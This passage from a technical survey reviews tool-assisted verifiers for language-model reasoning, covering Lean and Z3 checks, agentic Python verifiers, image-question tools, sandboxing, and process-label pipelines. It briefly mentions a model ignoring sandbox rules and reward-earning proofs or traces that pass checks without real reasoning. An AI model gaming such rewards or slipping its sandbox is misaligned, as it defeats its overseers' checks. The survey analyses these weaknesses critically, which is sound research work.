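The program can run only steps that name an operation from a fixed library of 128 calculations, such as kinetic energy or the roots of a quadratic, and 15 logical moves. A step lists the operation, pointers to the quantities it uses, and the claimed result with its unit. The program first checks that the inputs have the right types. It then carries out the operation and compares the true value $v$ with the claimed value $\hat v$, requiring

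$$\frac{|v-\hat v|}{\max(|v|,\varepsilon)} < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-5}.$$

Finally it compares the units using Pint, a Python library that treats joules and kg·m²/s² as the same thing.

A relative tolerance scales with the size of the number, which suits physics better than a fixed tolerance of half a cent. The one here is strict enough to reject sensible rounding. A price of $19.99 with 8% tax comes to $21.5892, and a step that rounds this to $21.59 fails because it is off by about 4 parts in 100,000. Accepting such steps would require a looser tolerance or a separate rounding operation.

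One of the paper's examples shows why the program needs the PRM. A question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is $\frac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 3^2 = 9$ joules. A step that computes momentum instead gets $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ kg·m/s. Its arithmetic is right and its unit is correct for momentum, so it passes all three checks. The error can only be found by comparing the step with the question. Zi and colleagues train their PRM on pairs of steps like these, where both pass the program's checks but only one answers the question.

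The program also has an undecided outcome. It returns "unverified" for operations it can't run, such as a geometric insight, and the PRM then judges the step alone. It returned "unverified" for 4.2% of operations in the algebra and calculus part of MATH500, 38.5% in geometry, and 26.1% on AIME 2024, a hard American competition. With this fallback, the system scored 89.6%, 71.5% and 33.3% on the three sets, against 85.1%, 68.3% and 26.7% for a standard PRM. The AIME gain amounts to only two more right answers, because that year's two exams have 30 questions in all.

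The logical moves include an equivalence test, which passes if SymPy-style simplification reduces the difference between two expressions to 0. Zi and colleagues don't describe an undecided result for this test. If the program treats every other result as a failure, it will discard some correct rewritings.

On ProcessBench the full system averaged 74.2, and the PRM alone averaged 68.8. A standard PRM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5, so the program mostly made up for a weaker PRM. The program only rejects steps, so it cannot cause more error-free solutions to pass. Yet the share of error-free solutions that passed rose on all four subsets, for example from 80.2% to 84.5% on OlympiadBench. The two versions must differ in some other way, perhaps in the threshold for accepting a step, so the full 5.4-point gain can't be credited to the program.

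The program also saves computation because it runs in milliseconds and discards invalid steps before the PRM scores them. In a search for solutions on MATH, this cut the PRM's work by 28%. When Zi and colleagues used the savings to widen the search, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.8% with the same total computation.

### Steps in a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean checks complete proofs in a formal language, down to the basic rules of logic. The example with two equations looks like this in Lean:

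```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h1 : a + b = 10) (h2 : a - b = 4) : a = 7 := by
  linarith
```

The first line states the premises and the conclusion. The second gives the proof, here a single tactic (a command that builds part of a proof) for linear arithmetic. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every proof, then accepts or rejects the result. Lean also checks each tactic separately, as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains, so it can confirm that a step is sound even when the proof is unfinished.

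A Python program can test the rule that a number is divisible by three exactly when its digits sum to a multiple of three, but only for the numbers it tries. Lean can prove the rule for all numbers, and it can handle induction, which is awkward for an SMT solver. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among the claims that general programming languages tend to miss.

Liu and colleagues' system turns each step of a solution into a Lean statement whose premises are what the step starts from and whose conclusion is what it claims. A second model, trained to write Lean proofs, then tries to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states: nothing to verify, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. A step in the last state may still be correct, because the translation may have been faulty or the prover may have run out of attempts. So instead of rejecting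 a solution for one unproved step, they train a very small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score.

In a collection of 30,809 such statements, the prover succeeded on 81.2%. The rate was lowest in geometry, at 72.3%, and Liu and colleagues note that geometry and combinatorics are hard to express in Lean. They then used the scores to choose among five solutions by Llama 3.1 to each MATH500 problem. The chosen solution was correct 55.1% of the time using Lean's evidence alone, 58.1% using the best PRM, and 60.0% using both. Combining that PRM with a different kind of reward model gave 59.6%, so for Llama the proofs helped only slightly more than a second reward model did. For another model, DeepSeek-Math, using Lean with a PRM beat the best such combination by 2.3 points.

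A counter-proof can distinguish a wrong step from one that the prover merely failed to prove. In *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model calls Lean on the important steps while it is still solving the problem. For each step, a prover tries to prove the statement and its negation at the same time. In the example without $a-b=4$, the negation is that some $a$ and $b$ satisfy $a+b=10$ with $a \neq 7$, and $a=0$, $b=10$ proves it. HERMES thus returns the same three outcomes as Z3: proved, counter-proof found, or verification failed.

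HERMES also checks the translation by having a model turn the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original step. This catches some mistranslations, though the comparison still depends on a model's judgment. HERMES stores proved steps in a memory so that later statements can use them as premises.

Translation can also change the meaning of "false". *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) used Lean to check answers to logic questions, and the results matched the benchmark's labels on 99.0% of the true cases but only 36.6% of the false ones. In the benchmark, a statement is false if it can't be derived from the given facts. In Lean's classical logic, such a statement is only unproved, and its negation may be unprovable as well. Most of the disagreement therefore came from this difference in definitions, and a translator would have to add the benchmark's definition as an extra rule.

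A single formal proof of the whole problem does not check the individual reasoning steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a trial in which a model reasoned in words and then wrote a full Lean proof to earn a training reward. Only 13.77% and 4.35% of attempts earned the reward on two sets of logic problems. The proofs that compiled were typically a single automatic tactic with little connection to the preceding reasoning. Such a proof may confirm the answer without exposing errors in the argument. Hu and Grechuk (2025), in *StepProof*, avoid this problem by verifying a written proof sentence by sentence. They found that small manual edits to the wording improved the translation into formal language, which suggests that the translation is sensitive to phrasing.

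Researchers disagree about how much computation Lean checks take. Liu and colleagues averaged about one translation and seven proof attempts per step, and estimate that this takes four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. Ospanov and colleagues argue that HERMES takes no more computation than a PRM, and report up to 40% higher accuracy on hard problem sets with 80% less computation than reward-based methods. The estimates differ partly because HERMES checks only a few steps of a single solution, while the reward-based methods it is compared with score several complete solutions. The theoretical argument for HERMES also assumes that the PRM rereads the solution at every step, although a PRM that only outputs scores can do it in one pass.

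Prices have fallen since then. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that its search costs two to three cents per additional proof, using small commercial models and about five calls to Lean per theorem. Those theorems were already in Lean, so the cost excludes translation, which a step verifier can't skip. *Magenta* (2026) connects a reasoning model to two different Lean provers, and both verified every problem of AIME 2026. The formal proofs were roughly 11,000 tokens long for one prover and 20,000 for the other. Verifying every problem took about 60,000 tokens from the reasoning model with one prover and 900,000 with the other. The lower figure excludes work inside the prover, where a single call can contain hundreds of queries to Lean.

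Lean is also limited by its libraries. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, point out that these libraries lack much of what current research mathematics needs, and that formalizing one piece of research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Their alternative keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary English. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks the modules one at a time, much as MATH-VF limits each check to the statements it needs.

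They tested it on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. With the modules, the model found clearly more of these errors and raised fewer false alarms than when it read the papers directly. On competition proofs, which are shorter, both methods found about 90% of the errors, though the modular one again raised fewer false alarms. No kernel checks these verdicts, so a module can still pass because the model accepted a bad argument.

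## Verifiers that choose when to call a tool

GenPRM writes one program for every step of a solution, although a long derivation may need several, each based on the previous one's output. Other verifiers choose whether, when, and how often to call a tool. This avoids unnecessary calls, but the verifier may skip a check that would have exposed an error.

### The forward and backward agents

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, describe the Agentic Verifier, which can run Python while judging solutions to mathematics problems. The main version starts from Qwen3-4B, a small general reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It goes through each solution twice, under different instructions. As the forward agent, it starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the ones before. As the backward agent, it works back from the final answer, checking whether the answer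 meets the problem's conditions and whether everything it depends on holds.

Suppose a rectangle has an area of 12 and its length is one more than its width. A solution starts from $w(w+1)=12$, factors $w^2+w-12$ into $(w-3)(w+4)$, and gives the width as 3 or −4. The algebra is right at every step, so a forward agent may well pass the solution. A backward agent starts from the two answers and has to check whether each could be a width, which rules out −4.

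When the verifier ranks solutions for Best-of-N, it averages the two agents' probabilities that each solution is correct. If the forward agent gives the rectangle solution 0.9 and the backward agent gives it 0.1, it scores 0.5 and ranks below any solution that both agents rate as probably correct. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule when the verifier sends feedback to the model that wrote the solution. Both agents must approve the solution, and if either objects, the verifier runs once more to write suggestions for a new attempt.

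### Plan, validate, verdict

Each agent works through three stages, and the surrounding software supplies the instructions for each stage when the previous one ends.

In the planning stage, the agent lists the checks it intends to make. It is instructed not to calculate anything or judge the solution yet. In the validation stage, it works through the list and must end each turn with a Python program, a marker that the current check is finished, or a marker that ends the analysis because every check is done or it has found a clear error. In the verdict stage, it reviews its checks and answers True or False.

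The validation stage produces a record of the form

$$\mathcal{H} = (s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \dots),$$

where $s$ is a thought in words, $a$ is an action (a program) and $o$ is the observation, meaning the output that the interpreter returns. GenPRM goes through the same sequence of critique, program and output once per step. The Agentic Verifier can go through it several times for one check or leave out the program altogether.

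One of the paper's worked examples shows how an agent uses this freedom. Two polynomials with unknown coefficients, $4t^2+bt-2$ and $3t^2+5t+a$, multiply to give $12t^4+26t^3-8t^2-16t+6$, and the task is to find $a+b$. The solution expands the product incorrectly and arrives at $a=-3$ and $b=\frac{11}{2}$. The backward agent plans to check the expansion, then the equations that the solution takes from it, then the reported values. It first multiplies out the product by hand and finds that two of the solution's coefficients disagree with its own. Only then does it call SymPy, whose expansion matches the agent's. It needs no program for the last check, because the $t^3$ terms require $3b+20=26$ and $b=\frac{11}{2}$ gives 36.5. (The correct values are $a=-3$ and $b=2$.)

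In this case the tool confirmed an error that the agent had already found. In another example, the forward agent rejected a solution about the roots of a degree-10 polynomial without calling the tool. The solution claimed that the roots sum to zero, and the agent worked out from the coefficients that they do not.

An agent may call Python at most three times per solution. On average the forward agent made 0.9 calls and the backward agent 0.7, and the limit blocked only about 2% of attempted calls. Zhang and colleagues found that verifications ending in a right verdict averaged 1.60 calls, compared with 1.34 for those ending in a wrong one. The median for wrong verdicts was zero, so the verifier reached at least half of them without running any code. The verifier may have skipped checks it needed, or the hardest solutions to judge may contain little that a program can test.

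Although the agents check a solution piece by piece, the verifier outputs one verdict for the whole solution. Its intermediate findings remain in the text but receive no separate scores. By the usual definitions, it is therefore closer to an outcome reward model with written reasoning than to a PRM. Zhang and colleagues do not test it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step.

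### Training on verdicts

Zhang and colleagues took training problems from three public mathematics collections, sampled eight solutions per problem, and dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. They then had a language model act as the forward or backward agent on the remaining solutions, and kept a trace only if its verdict matched the known label. This left 15,000 traces, which the verifier learns to reproduce in the first stage of training.

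The loss for this stage leaves out the tool outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \neq o_i]\,\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid \mathcal{H}_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is one segment of the trace, $\mathcal{H}_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the segment. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for thoughts and programs and 0 for observations, so the model reads the interpreter's outputs but is not trained to predict them. Training on observations would teach the model to invent plausible outputs, when the verifier should rely on the real interpreter.

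The second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples. The verifier writes eight traces per sample, and each trace earns +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each trace relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so a right trace gets about +0.58 and a wrong one about −1.73. Zhang and colleagues discard groups in which all eight verdicts agree, because every trace earns the same reward.

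Both stages reward only the verdict, so a trace that runs an irrelevant program and then guesses correctly counts as good. Each problem comes with a reference answer, so the labels presumably record whether a solution's final answer matched it. If so, training also penalizes a verifier for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and such solutions are common on hard problems.

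### Best-of-N against PRMs without tools

To test the verifier, Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had every verifier choose from the same pool. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. Gaokao2023 contains problems from Chinese university entrance exams. The first three verifiers are PRMs that only output scores.

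| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Skywork-PRM | 65.6 | 93.4 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 66.6 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B as a critic, no tools | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Agentic Verifier (Qwen3-4B) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Agentic Verifier (Llama 3, 8B) | 60.6 | 90.7 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

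The 4B Agentic Verifier beats the best PRM by 8.8 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on Gaokao2023. Its lead on AIME 2024 is two problems. The PRM wins on GSM8K, including with pools of 32 and 64 solutions, so the paper's claim to the best results on every benchmark does not hold. The 25.2% gain in the abstract is the verifier's lead in percentage points on MATH500 over an outcome reward model that scored 53.8, far below the PRMs.

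The results depend heavily on the underlying model. Qwen3-4B already beats every PRM on MATH500 as an ordinary critic, while the version built on Llama 3 falls well behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on all four sets. The critic may have been at a disadvantage, because its prompt refers to an "Expected Answer" that the input does not contain. Without Python, the Agentic Verifier still scores 77.4 on MATH500, so most of its lead over the critic does not depend on the tool.

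The effect of the training is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that the method beat the plain critic by up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023 before any training, and that each training stage then improved it. But they also compare models of different sizes, all described as untrained, and the 4B figures in that comparison are identical to those of the trained verifier, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

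These gains require more tokens and time. Judging one solution with both agents takes about 8,300 tokens and 11 rounds, compared with 2,560 tokens for the plain critic. With 128 verifications running at once on the same hardware, the agents took 323 seconds and the critic took 119. At N = 128, the agents use more than a million tokens per problem.

The verifier gave more useful feedback than the critics without tools. One round of its comments raised the solving model's accuracy on Gaokao2023 from about 37% to 75.6%, compared with 67.0% after comments from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Further rounds added little, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 33.3% in the second round.

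### Asking questions about an image

Running a program cannot show whether a solution has misread a chart. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a step verifier for mathematics problems with pictures, and its tool is another model that answers questions about the picture. They had found that about a third of the mistakes made by an earlier PRM for such problems came from failing to catch a false description of the image.

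TIM-PRM tries to prevent sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever text is in front of it. A verifier that has just read "the graph is a parabola" is likely to see a parabola in the image. TIM-PRM instead writes an open question, such as what shape the graph has, and sends it with the image to a second model. That model never sees the solution, so the solution's claim can't influence its answer. The verifier then compares the answer with the step.

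For each step, TIM-PRM writes a plan, calls the tool if the plan requires it, analyses the result, and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect. In one example, a step adds up a product's sales across four stores from a heatmap. The verifier queries the tool for the four values, receives 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the total of 571 by adding them in words. It has no code interpreter, and Kuang and colleagues name calculation and logic errors as a gap that an interpreter or symbolic solver could fill.

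They trained it on about 13,000 examples in which a larger model wrote the plans, questions and verdicts. Because most steps in the data were correct, they gave solutions with an error ten times the weight of the others, which raised the F1 of the 2-billion-parameter version from 56.7 to 60.3.

On VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels on every step, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 61.7 for classifying all steps as right or wrong, a different measure from the ProcessBench F1. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from, reached 61.1, so training and the tool together added very little. They helped more with finding the first wrong step, where the F1 rose from 17.2 to 26.4. VisualPRM-8B, a PRM for images that only outputs scores, reached 55.9 and 9.9 on the two measures.

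Kuang and colleagues claim that a stronger question-answering model makes the verifier better. With their 2-billion-parameter verifier, F1 rose from 58.6 to 60.7 when the answering model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but fell slightly to 60.3 at 30 billion. The experiments also include no version without the tool, so the gain in locating errors may come more from the extra weight on flawed solutions than from the questions.

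TIM-PRM called the tool on 21.6% of correct steps and 20.4% of incorrect ones. Kuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice depends on the kind of step, such as whether it involves reading a chart. The verifier did not use the tool more often on incorrect steps, and it judged nearly four-fifths of them without outside evidence.

### Stopping at the first failed claim

The verifiers described so far check the solution's steps or the items in their own plan. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for requirements that the solution may never mention. Its method, AGPV, gives one language model several roles, each with its own prompt, and runs a cycle of checking and repair without special training.

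The model begins the cycle by extracting an ordered list of key claims from the solution and planning how to test each one. A step may contain several claims, and a claim may come from the problem rather than from a written step. If a problem asks for all real solutions of $x^2=4$ and the solution gives only $x=2$, substituting 2 into the equation reveals no error. AGPV adds the claim that the list of solutions is complete, which fails because −2 is missing.

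The model then tests the claims in order. It judges simple ones directly, and for the rest it sends a request to a shared toolbox, where another role turns the request into Python code that may use SymPy or Z3. It stops at the first claim that fails, since later claims may rest on the faulty one. (In the polynomial example above, the Agentic Verifier's forward agent finds the first error and carries on through the rest of its plan.)

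Another role summarizes what failed, includes the tool's output, and identifies where the repair should start. The model keeps the sound part of the solution and redoes the rest. If the repair changes the final answer, the model writes a new list of claims. Otherwise, it updates the old list to fit the revised reasoning. The software compares answers as strings, so a change from 1/2 to 0.5 triggers a new list. The cycle ends when every claim passes or after a fixed number of rounds. If it reaches that limit, AGPV returns the latest version without checking it again.

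One problem was to count the circular arrangements of the numbers 1 to 7 in which no two neighbours have a product above 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 28. AGPV's program listed every valid arrangement, counted 56, and confirmed the solution's claim that 7 must sit between 1 and 2. The repair kept that claim and found the missing arrangements, which have 6 next to 1. The check solved the problem by brute force, which works here because seven numbers have only 5,040 orderings.

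Zou and colleagues prove that AGPV's final answer is correct and complete if all claims pass, the claims cover everything the problem requires, and each check is reliable. The proof is a short induction in which the first claim follows from the problem, the second from the problem and the first, and so on. The hard part is meeting the conditions. In their experiments, 24.6% of the solutions that passed the first round of checks had wrong answers.

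AGPV still raised accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8% across four models with their reasoning modes switched off and 170 competition problems. The best competing method, Self-Refine, reached 50.3%. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its own solution in words. AGPV corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. It also used more tokens. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same budget on one of the models, Self-Refine scored 59.4% and AGPV 54.7% at 40,000 tokens per problem, but at 90,000 tokens AGPV scored 65.9% and Self-Refine 61.8%.

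### What it takes to run the code

Each of these systems except TIM-PRM runs programs that a language model has written. Nobody has reviewed these programs, and one may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files. Developers therefore run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents a faulty program from damaging the rest of the machine.

The Agentic Verifier's instructions ban operating-system commands, reading or writing files, network access and Python's `input()`, which would leave the program waiting for someone to type. They also tell the model to import only what it needs and to return results through `print`. A model may ignore these instructions, so the sandbox has to block the banned operations itself.

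To handle programs that never finish, AGPV stops each program after 120 seconds. A verifier should treat a timed-out check as undecided, like Z3's `unknown`. Roughly one in ten of the Agentic Verifier's Python calls ended in an error, and fewer than one in a thousand timed out. After an error, the model can read the message and try again, but every retry counts towards the limit of three.

Budgets matter most during training. With eight traces for each of 50,000 samples and up to three calls per trace, the reinforcement learning stage of AgentV-RL could run up to 1.2 million programs. AGPV does no training and sets a much higher limit, warning the model after 100 programs on a problem and stopping it after 120. It averaged 1.5 to 11 runs per problem, depending on the model. It also stores successful results and reuses them if the model repeats a request within the same problem.

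Scientific tools are hard to run within these limits. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, and prepared its training data in a sandbox with scientific Python libraries and a limit of 300 seconds per program. Some of the tools, such as BLAST, which searches databases for similar protein or gene sequences, run on remote servers, so banning all network access would disable them. When an untrained model judged steps that used tools on molecules and proteins, running the code raised its accuracy from 51% to 86% (81% in the paper's prose). However, the average time per query rose from under a second to 283 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the tools.

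Sci-PRM avoids the wait by judging tool calls by reading them, without running the code. It was trained on steps whose code had been run during data preparation. On the same steps, it was right 76% of the time and took 0.76 seconds. It was much more accurate than the untrained model without execution, but less accurate than the model that runs the code.

Every model in the comparison had difficulty judging tool calls by reading alone. On a wider test set, Sci-PRM's F1 was 0.83 for steps without a tool call and 0.56 for steps with one, barely above the 0.559 of Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google. When Sci-PRM chose among several solutions, it beat a majority vote over eight answers by 1.5 to 2.1 points on three scientific benchmarks.

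## Tool checks as training labels and rewards

Sci-PRM runs no code when it judges a step, but the steps in its training data came with the output of real code runs. Tool checks can supply labels for training a verifier or rewards for training a model that solves problems. The interpreter or symbolic solver then runs during training rather than every time the model is used.

### Sampling solutions and estimating their chances

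GenPRM's training needed a right-or-wrong label and a critique with code for each step. Zhao and colleagues used models to produce both, starting from the 7,500 training problems in MATH.

Zhao and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, write solutions to each problem. They began each answer with "Step 1:" so that the model would number its own steps, because the common practice of splitting solutions at line breaks can break one thought into fragments. They sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem to get both right and wrong ones, and dropped the problem if all 2,048 were right or all were wrong.

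A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then estimated how promising each solution was after each step. It received the problem and the first $t$ steps and finished the solution $K$ times. The estimate is the share of these completions that reach the known answer $q^*$:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[q_j = q^*],$$

where $q_j$ is the answer of completion $j$. $K$ is 128 for problems that the model solves less than 10% of the time, 32 for those it solves at least 90% of the time, and 64 for the rest. An eight-step solution to a problem of middling difficulty therefore takes 512 completions. The only check so far is a comparison of final answers.

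Earlier pipelines labeled a step correct if its estimate $m_t$ was above zero. This rule accepts some faulty steps because a model can recover from a mistake. For example, if 5 of 64 completions repair an error in a step, $m_t$ is about 0.08 and the step is labeled correct.

### Relative Progress Estimation

Zhao and colleagues compare the chance of success after a step with the chance before it. They call this Relative Progress Estimation, and the quantity is a ratio:

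$$P_t = \frac{m_t}{m_{t-1}}.$$

A step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Suppose 48 of 64 completions succeed after step 2, so $m_2 = 0.75$, and only 36 succeed after step 3, so $m_3 = 0.5625$. Then $P_3 = 0.5625/0.75 = 0.75$, and step 3 gets the label "wrong", although the older rule would have passed it. With 40 successes after step 3, the ratio would be 0.83 and the step would pass. Once $m_t$ reaches zero, the pipeline sets it to zero for all later steps.

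The ratio adjusts for difficulty. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its success rate after a step is 9%, the ratio is 0.9 and the step passes, while a fixed 50% threshold would reject it. Zhao and colleagues want a good step to be "both correct and beneficial", so the rule can label a true statement "wrong" if it leads the solver into a harder calculation.

They trained GenPRM-7B with several rules and compared the average F1 on ProcessBench:

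| A step counts as correct if | Pass@1 | Maj@8 |
|---|---|---|
| $m_t > 0$ | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| $P_t \geq 0.1$ | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| $P_t \geq 0.5$ | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| $P_t \geq 0.8$ | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| $P_t \geq 1.0$ | 72.3 | 79.0 |

The gain over the older rule is 2 points, and it disappears at a threshold of 1. On the OlympiadBench subset, the older rule did better by 1.0 point at Pass@1 and 2.2 at Maj@8. The comparison also used the benchmark on which GenPRM reports its main results, so part of the advantage of the 0.8 threshold may be luck that wouldn't carry over to a new test set.

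Noise probably explains why a threshold of 1 does badly. A harmless step leaves the true chance of success unchanged, but two samples of 64 completions rarely have the same number of successes, and the second has fewer about half the time. A threshold of 0.8 tolerates more of this noise, especially on easier problems. Sampling error pushes a harmless step below 0.8 only 1 or 2% of the time when the true chance is 75%, but about a quarter of the time when it is 20%.

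Another problem is that the first step's ratio compares two different models. As Zhao and colleagues describe the method, $m_0$ comes from the model that wrote the solutions, but $m_1$ comes from the specialized model that completes them. If the solution-writing model solves a problem 40% of the time and the completion model 60%, a first step that only restates the problem gets a ratio of 1.5.

### Critiques, code and the consensus filter

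In the next stage, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, receives the problem and the whole solution, with instructions to analyze each paragraph and then write Python code that verifies every detail code can verify. The pipeline runs each program and inserts the output, and QwQ-32B continues from there. At the end it gives the number of the first wrong paragraph, or −1 if it found none. GenPRM later learns from these critiques one step at a time, although QwQ-32B had the whole solution when it wrote them.

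Each solution now has two sets of labels, one from the completions and one from QwQ-32B. If the labels disagree on any step, the pipeline discards the entire solution. This consensus filtering removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, which implies roughly 47,000 before filtering. The paper calls these examples problems, but they must be solutions, because only 7,500 problems went in.

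Discarding half the solutions doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad, because the rule requires the two labellers to agree on every step. GenPRM's own output on MATH averages about eight steps per solution. If the labellers agreed on 91% of steps, independently from one step to the next, they would agree on all eight steps in only about 47% of solutions.

Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand examples. GenPRM-7B scored 71.7 at Pass@1 with a quarter of the data, 74.5 with half, and 75.2 with all of it.

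### What agreement guarantees

Two labellers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each mislabels 10% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of steps and both wrong on 1%, so one in 82 of the labels they agree on is wrong. If they share half of their mistakes, they agree on 90% of steps instead of 82%, but one in 18 of those labels is wrong. A high rate of agreement is therefore evidence of good labels only if the labellers make different mistakes.

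In GenPRM, the labels from completions depend on the answer key, while those from QwQ-32B depend on its reading of the step and the output of its code. But all three models in the pipeline come from Alibaba's Qwen family and may share misconceptions, and filtering cannot remove a mistake that they all make.

The filter also can't supply examples that one labeller never produces. Suppose a step assumes without proof that a triangle is isosceles, and the assumption happens to be true. The completions still reach the right answer, so the ratio stays near 1 and the step gets the label "correct". The filter discards the solution if QwQ-32B marks the step as wrong, and otherwise keeps it with the wrong label. GenPRM therefore almost never trains on examples that mark a step as wrong when its flaw doesn't affect the answer. Such steps are common on hard problems.

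The agreement filter compares only labels, so it keeps an example even if QwQ-32B reached the right verdict with a muddled critique or a program that tests something irrelevant. AgentV-RL's training similarly accepts any trace with the right verdict. Zhao and colleagues vary the threshold and the use of code in their ablations but not the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### When a crash counts as a wrong step

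Sci-PRM is also cited as Zhao and colleagues, but it comes from a different team. It built its training set from scientific questions with known answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions that call Python libraries, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, wrote solutions that search the web. Generation paused at each call while the software ran it and returned the result. The set has 17,818 solutions and 72,144 steps according to the paper's table, though its text gives 86,314 steps.

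Labelling takes two stages. The first labels a step "wrong" if its code has a syntax error, crashes or runs longer than 300 seconds, or if its search returns nothing. In the second, one model continues from each remaining step to a final answer several times, while another judges the choice of tool, the tool's arguments and the use of its output. The step counts as correct only if the share of right answers reaches a fixed threshold. Unlike GenPRM's ratio, a fixed threshold penalizes good steps on hard questions.

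Counting a syntax error as a wrong step is fair here, because the code is part of the solution under review. A crash in a verifier's own test program, by contrast, is not evidence against the step being tested. Counting a timeout as a wrong step is harder to defend. The team reports that calls to scientific services often take one to five minutes, so a correct call to a busy server can hit the limit. An empty search result may also be correct, if the paper being searched for does not exist. The same step could get a different label on another day, and Sci-PRM cannot detect the difference because it only reads the code. It may learn that code which contacts remote servers is usually wrong. The developers could have retried such calls or left timed-out steps out of the training set.

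The labels in the test set seem harsh. They mark 27% of steps with a tool call as correct, compared with 78% of steps without one. These figures are the team's reported precision for a verifier that guesses at random, which equals the share of steps labelled correct. Gemini 3 Flash may really have gotten nearly three-quarters of its tool steps wrong, but timeouts and the fixed threshold could account for many of these labels.

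Given these shares, rejecting every step with a tool call would be right 73% of the time, slightly more often than Sci-PRM, which is right 71.5% of the time. On the molecule and protein questions, Sci-PRM reached 76%, and rejecting everything would reach 75%. Sci-PRM's F1 of 0.56 on tool steps is still higher than the 0.50 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, and the 0.35 of random guessing. Its F1 is much higher in physics (0.85) than in biology (0.54) or chemistry (0.49).

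Sci-PRM was more useful as a reward. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning, once with Sci-PRM scoring each step and once with an outcome reward model that scored only the result. On questions about biomolecules, accuracy was 54.6% with Sci-PRM and 40.2% with the outcome model. The lead was much smaller in chemistry (68.9% against 65.2%) and on laboratory protocols (69.6% against 68.7%). The biomolecule benchmark's training questions had also supplied many of Sci-PRM's training steps, so the large gain there may not carry over to unfamiliar material.

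### Labels and rewards from a solver

A formal prover can label reasoning steps without sampled completions, as FOVER does with Z3 and Isabelle. Lean's checks on single tactics can serve as rewards in the same way.

A prover's label records whether a step follows from its premises, whereas GenPRM's records whether the step helps. The isosceles assumption would fail a prover's test, but GenPRM's labels miss this kind of error because it does not harm the answer. However, a solution that restates the same fact ten times would get ten good labels from a prover. Labeling every unproved step "wrong" would also mislabel some valid steps.

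*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of repetition with SPRING, a method that trains small models on logic puzzles. The model writes the clues as formal constraints, reasons in steps that each pair an English sentence with a Z3 statement, and then gives its solution. Z3 applies the entailment test to each step, and further queries check whether the step adds anything.

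In an example puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cy live in houses 1 to 3, and the rules put one person in each house. The two clues are that Cy lives in house 1 and that Ben does not live in house 3.

- "Ben lives in house 2" is valid and novel. It follows from the clues, but not from the rules and the earlier steps alone.
- "Ann does not live in house 2" is then valid but not novel, because it follows from the previous step.
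- "Cy lives in house 1" only repeats a clue, and "Ann and Ben live in different houses" follows from the rules alone. Neither is novel.
- "Ben lives in house 1" is contradictory.

The novelty test has to leave out the clues, because every valid step follows from them and none would count as new if they were included.

The reward combines these findings with the final answer:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}},$$

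$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}},$$

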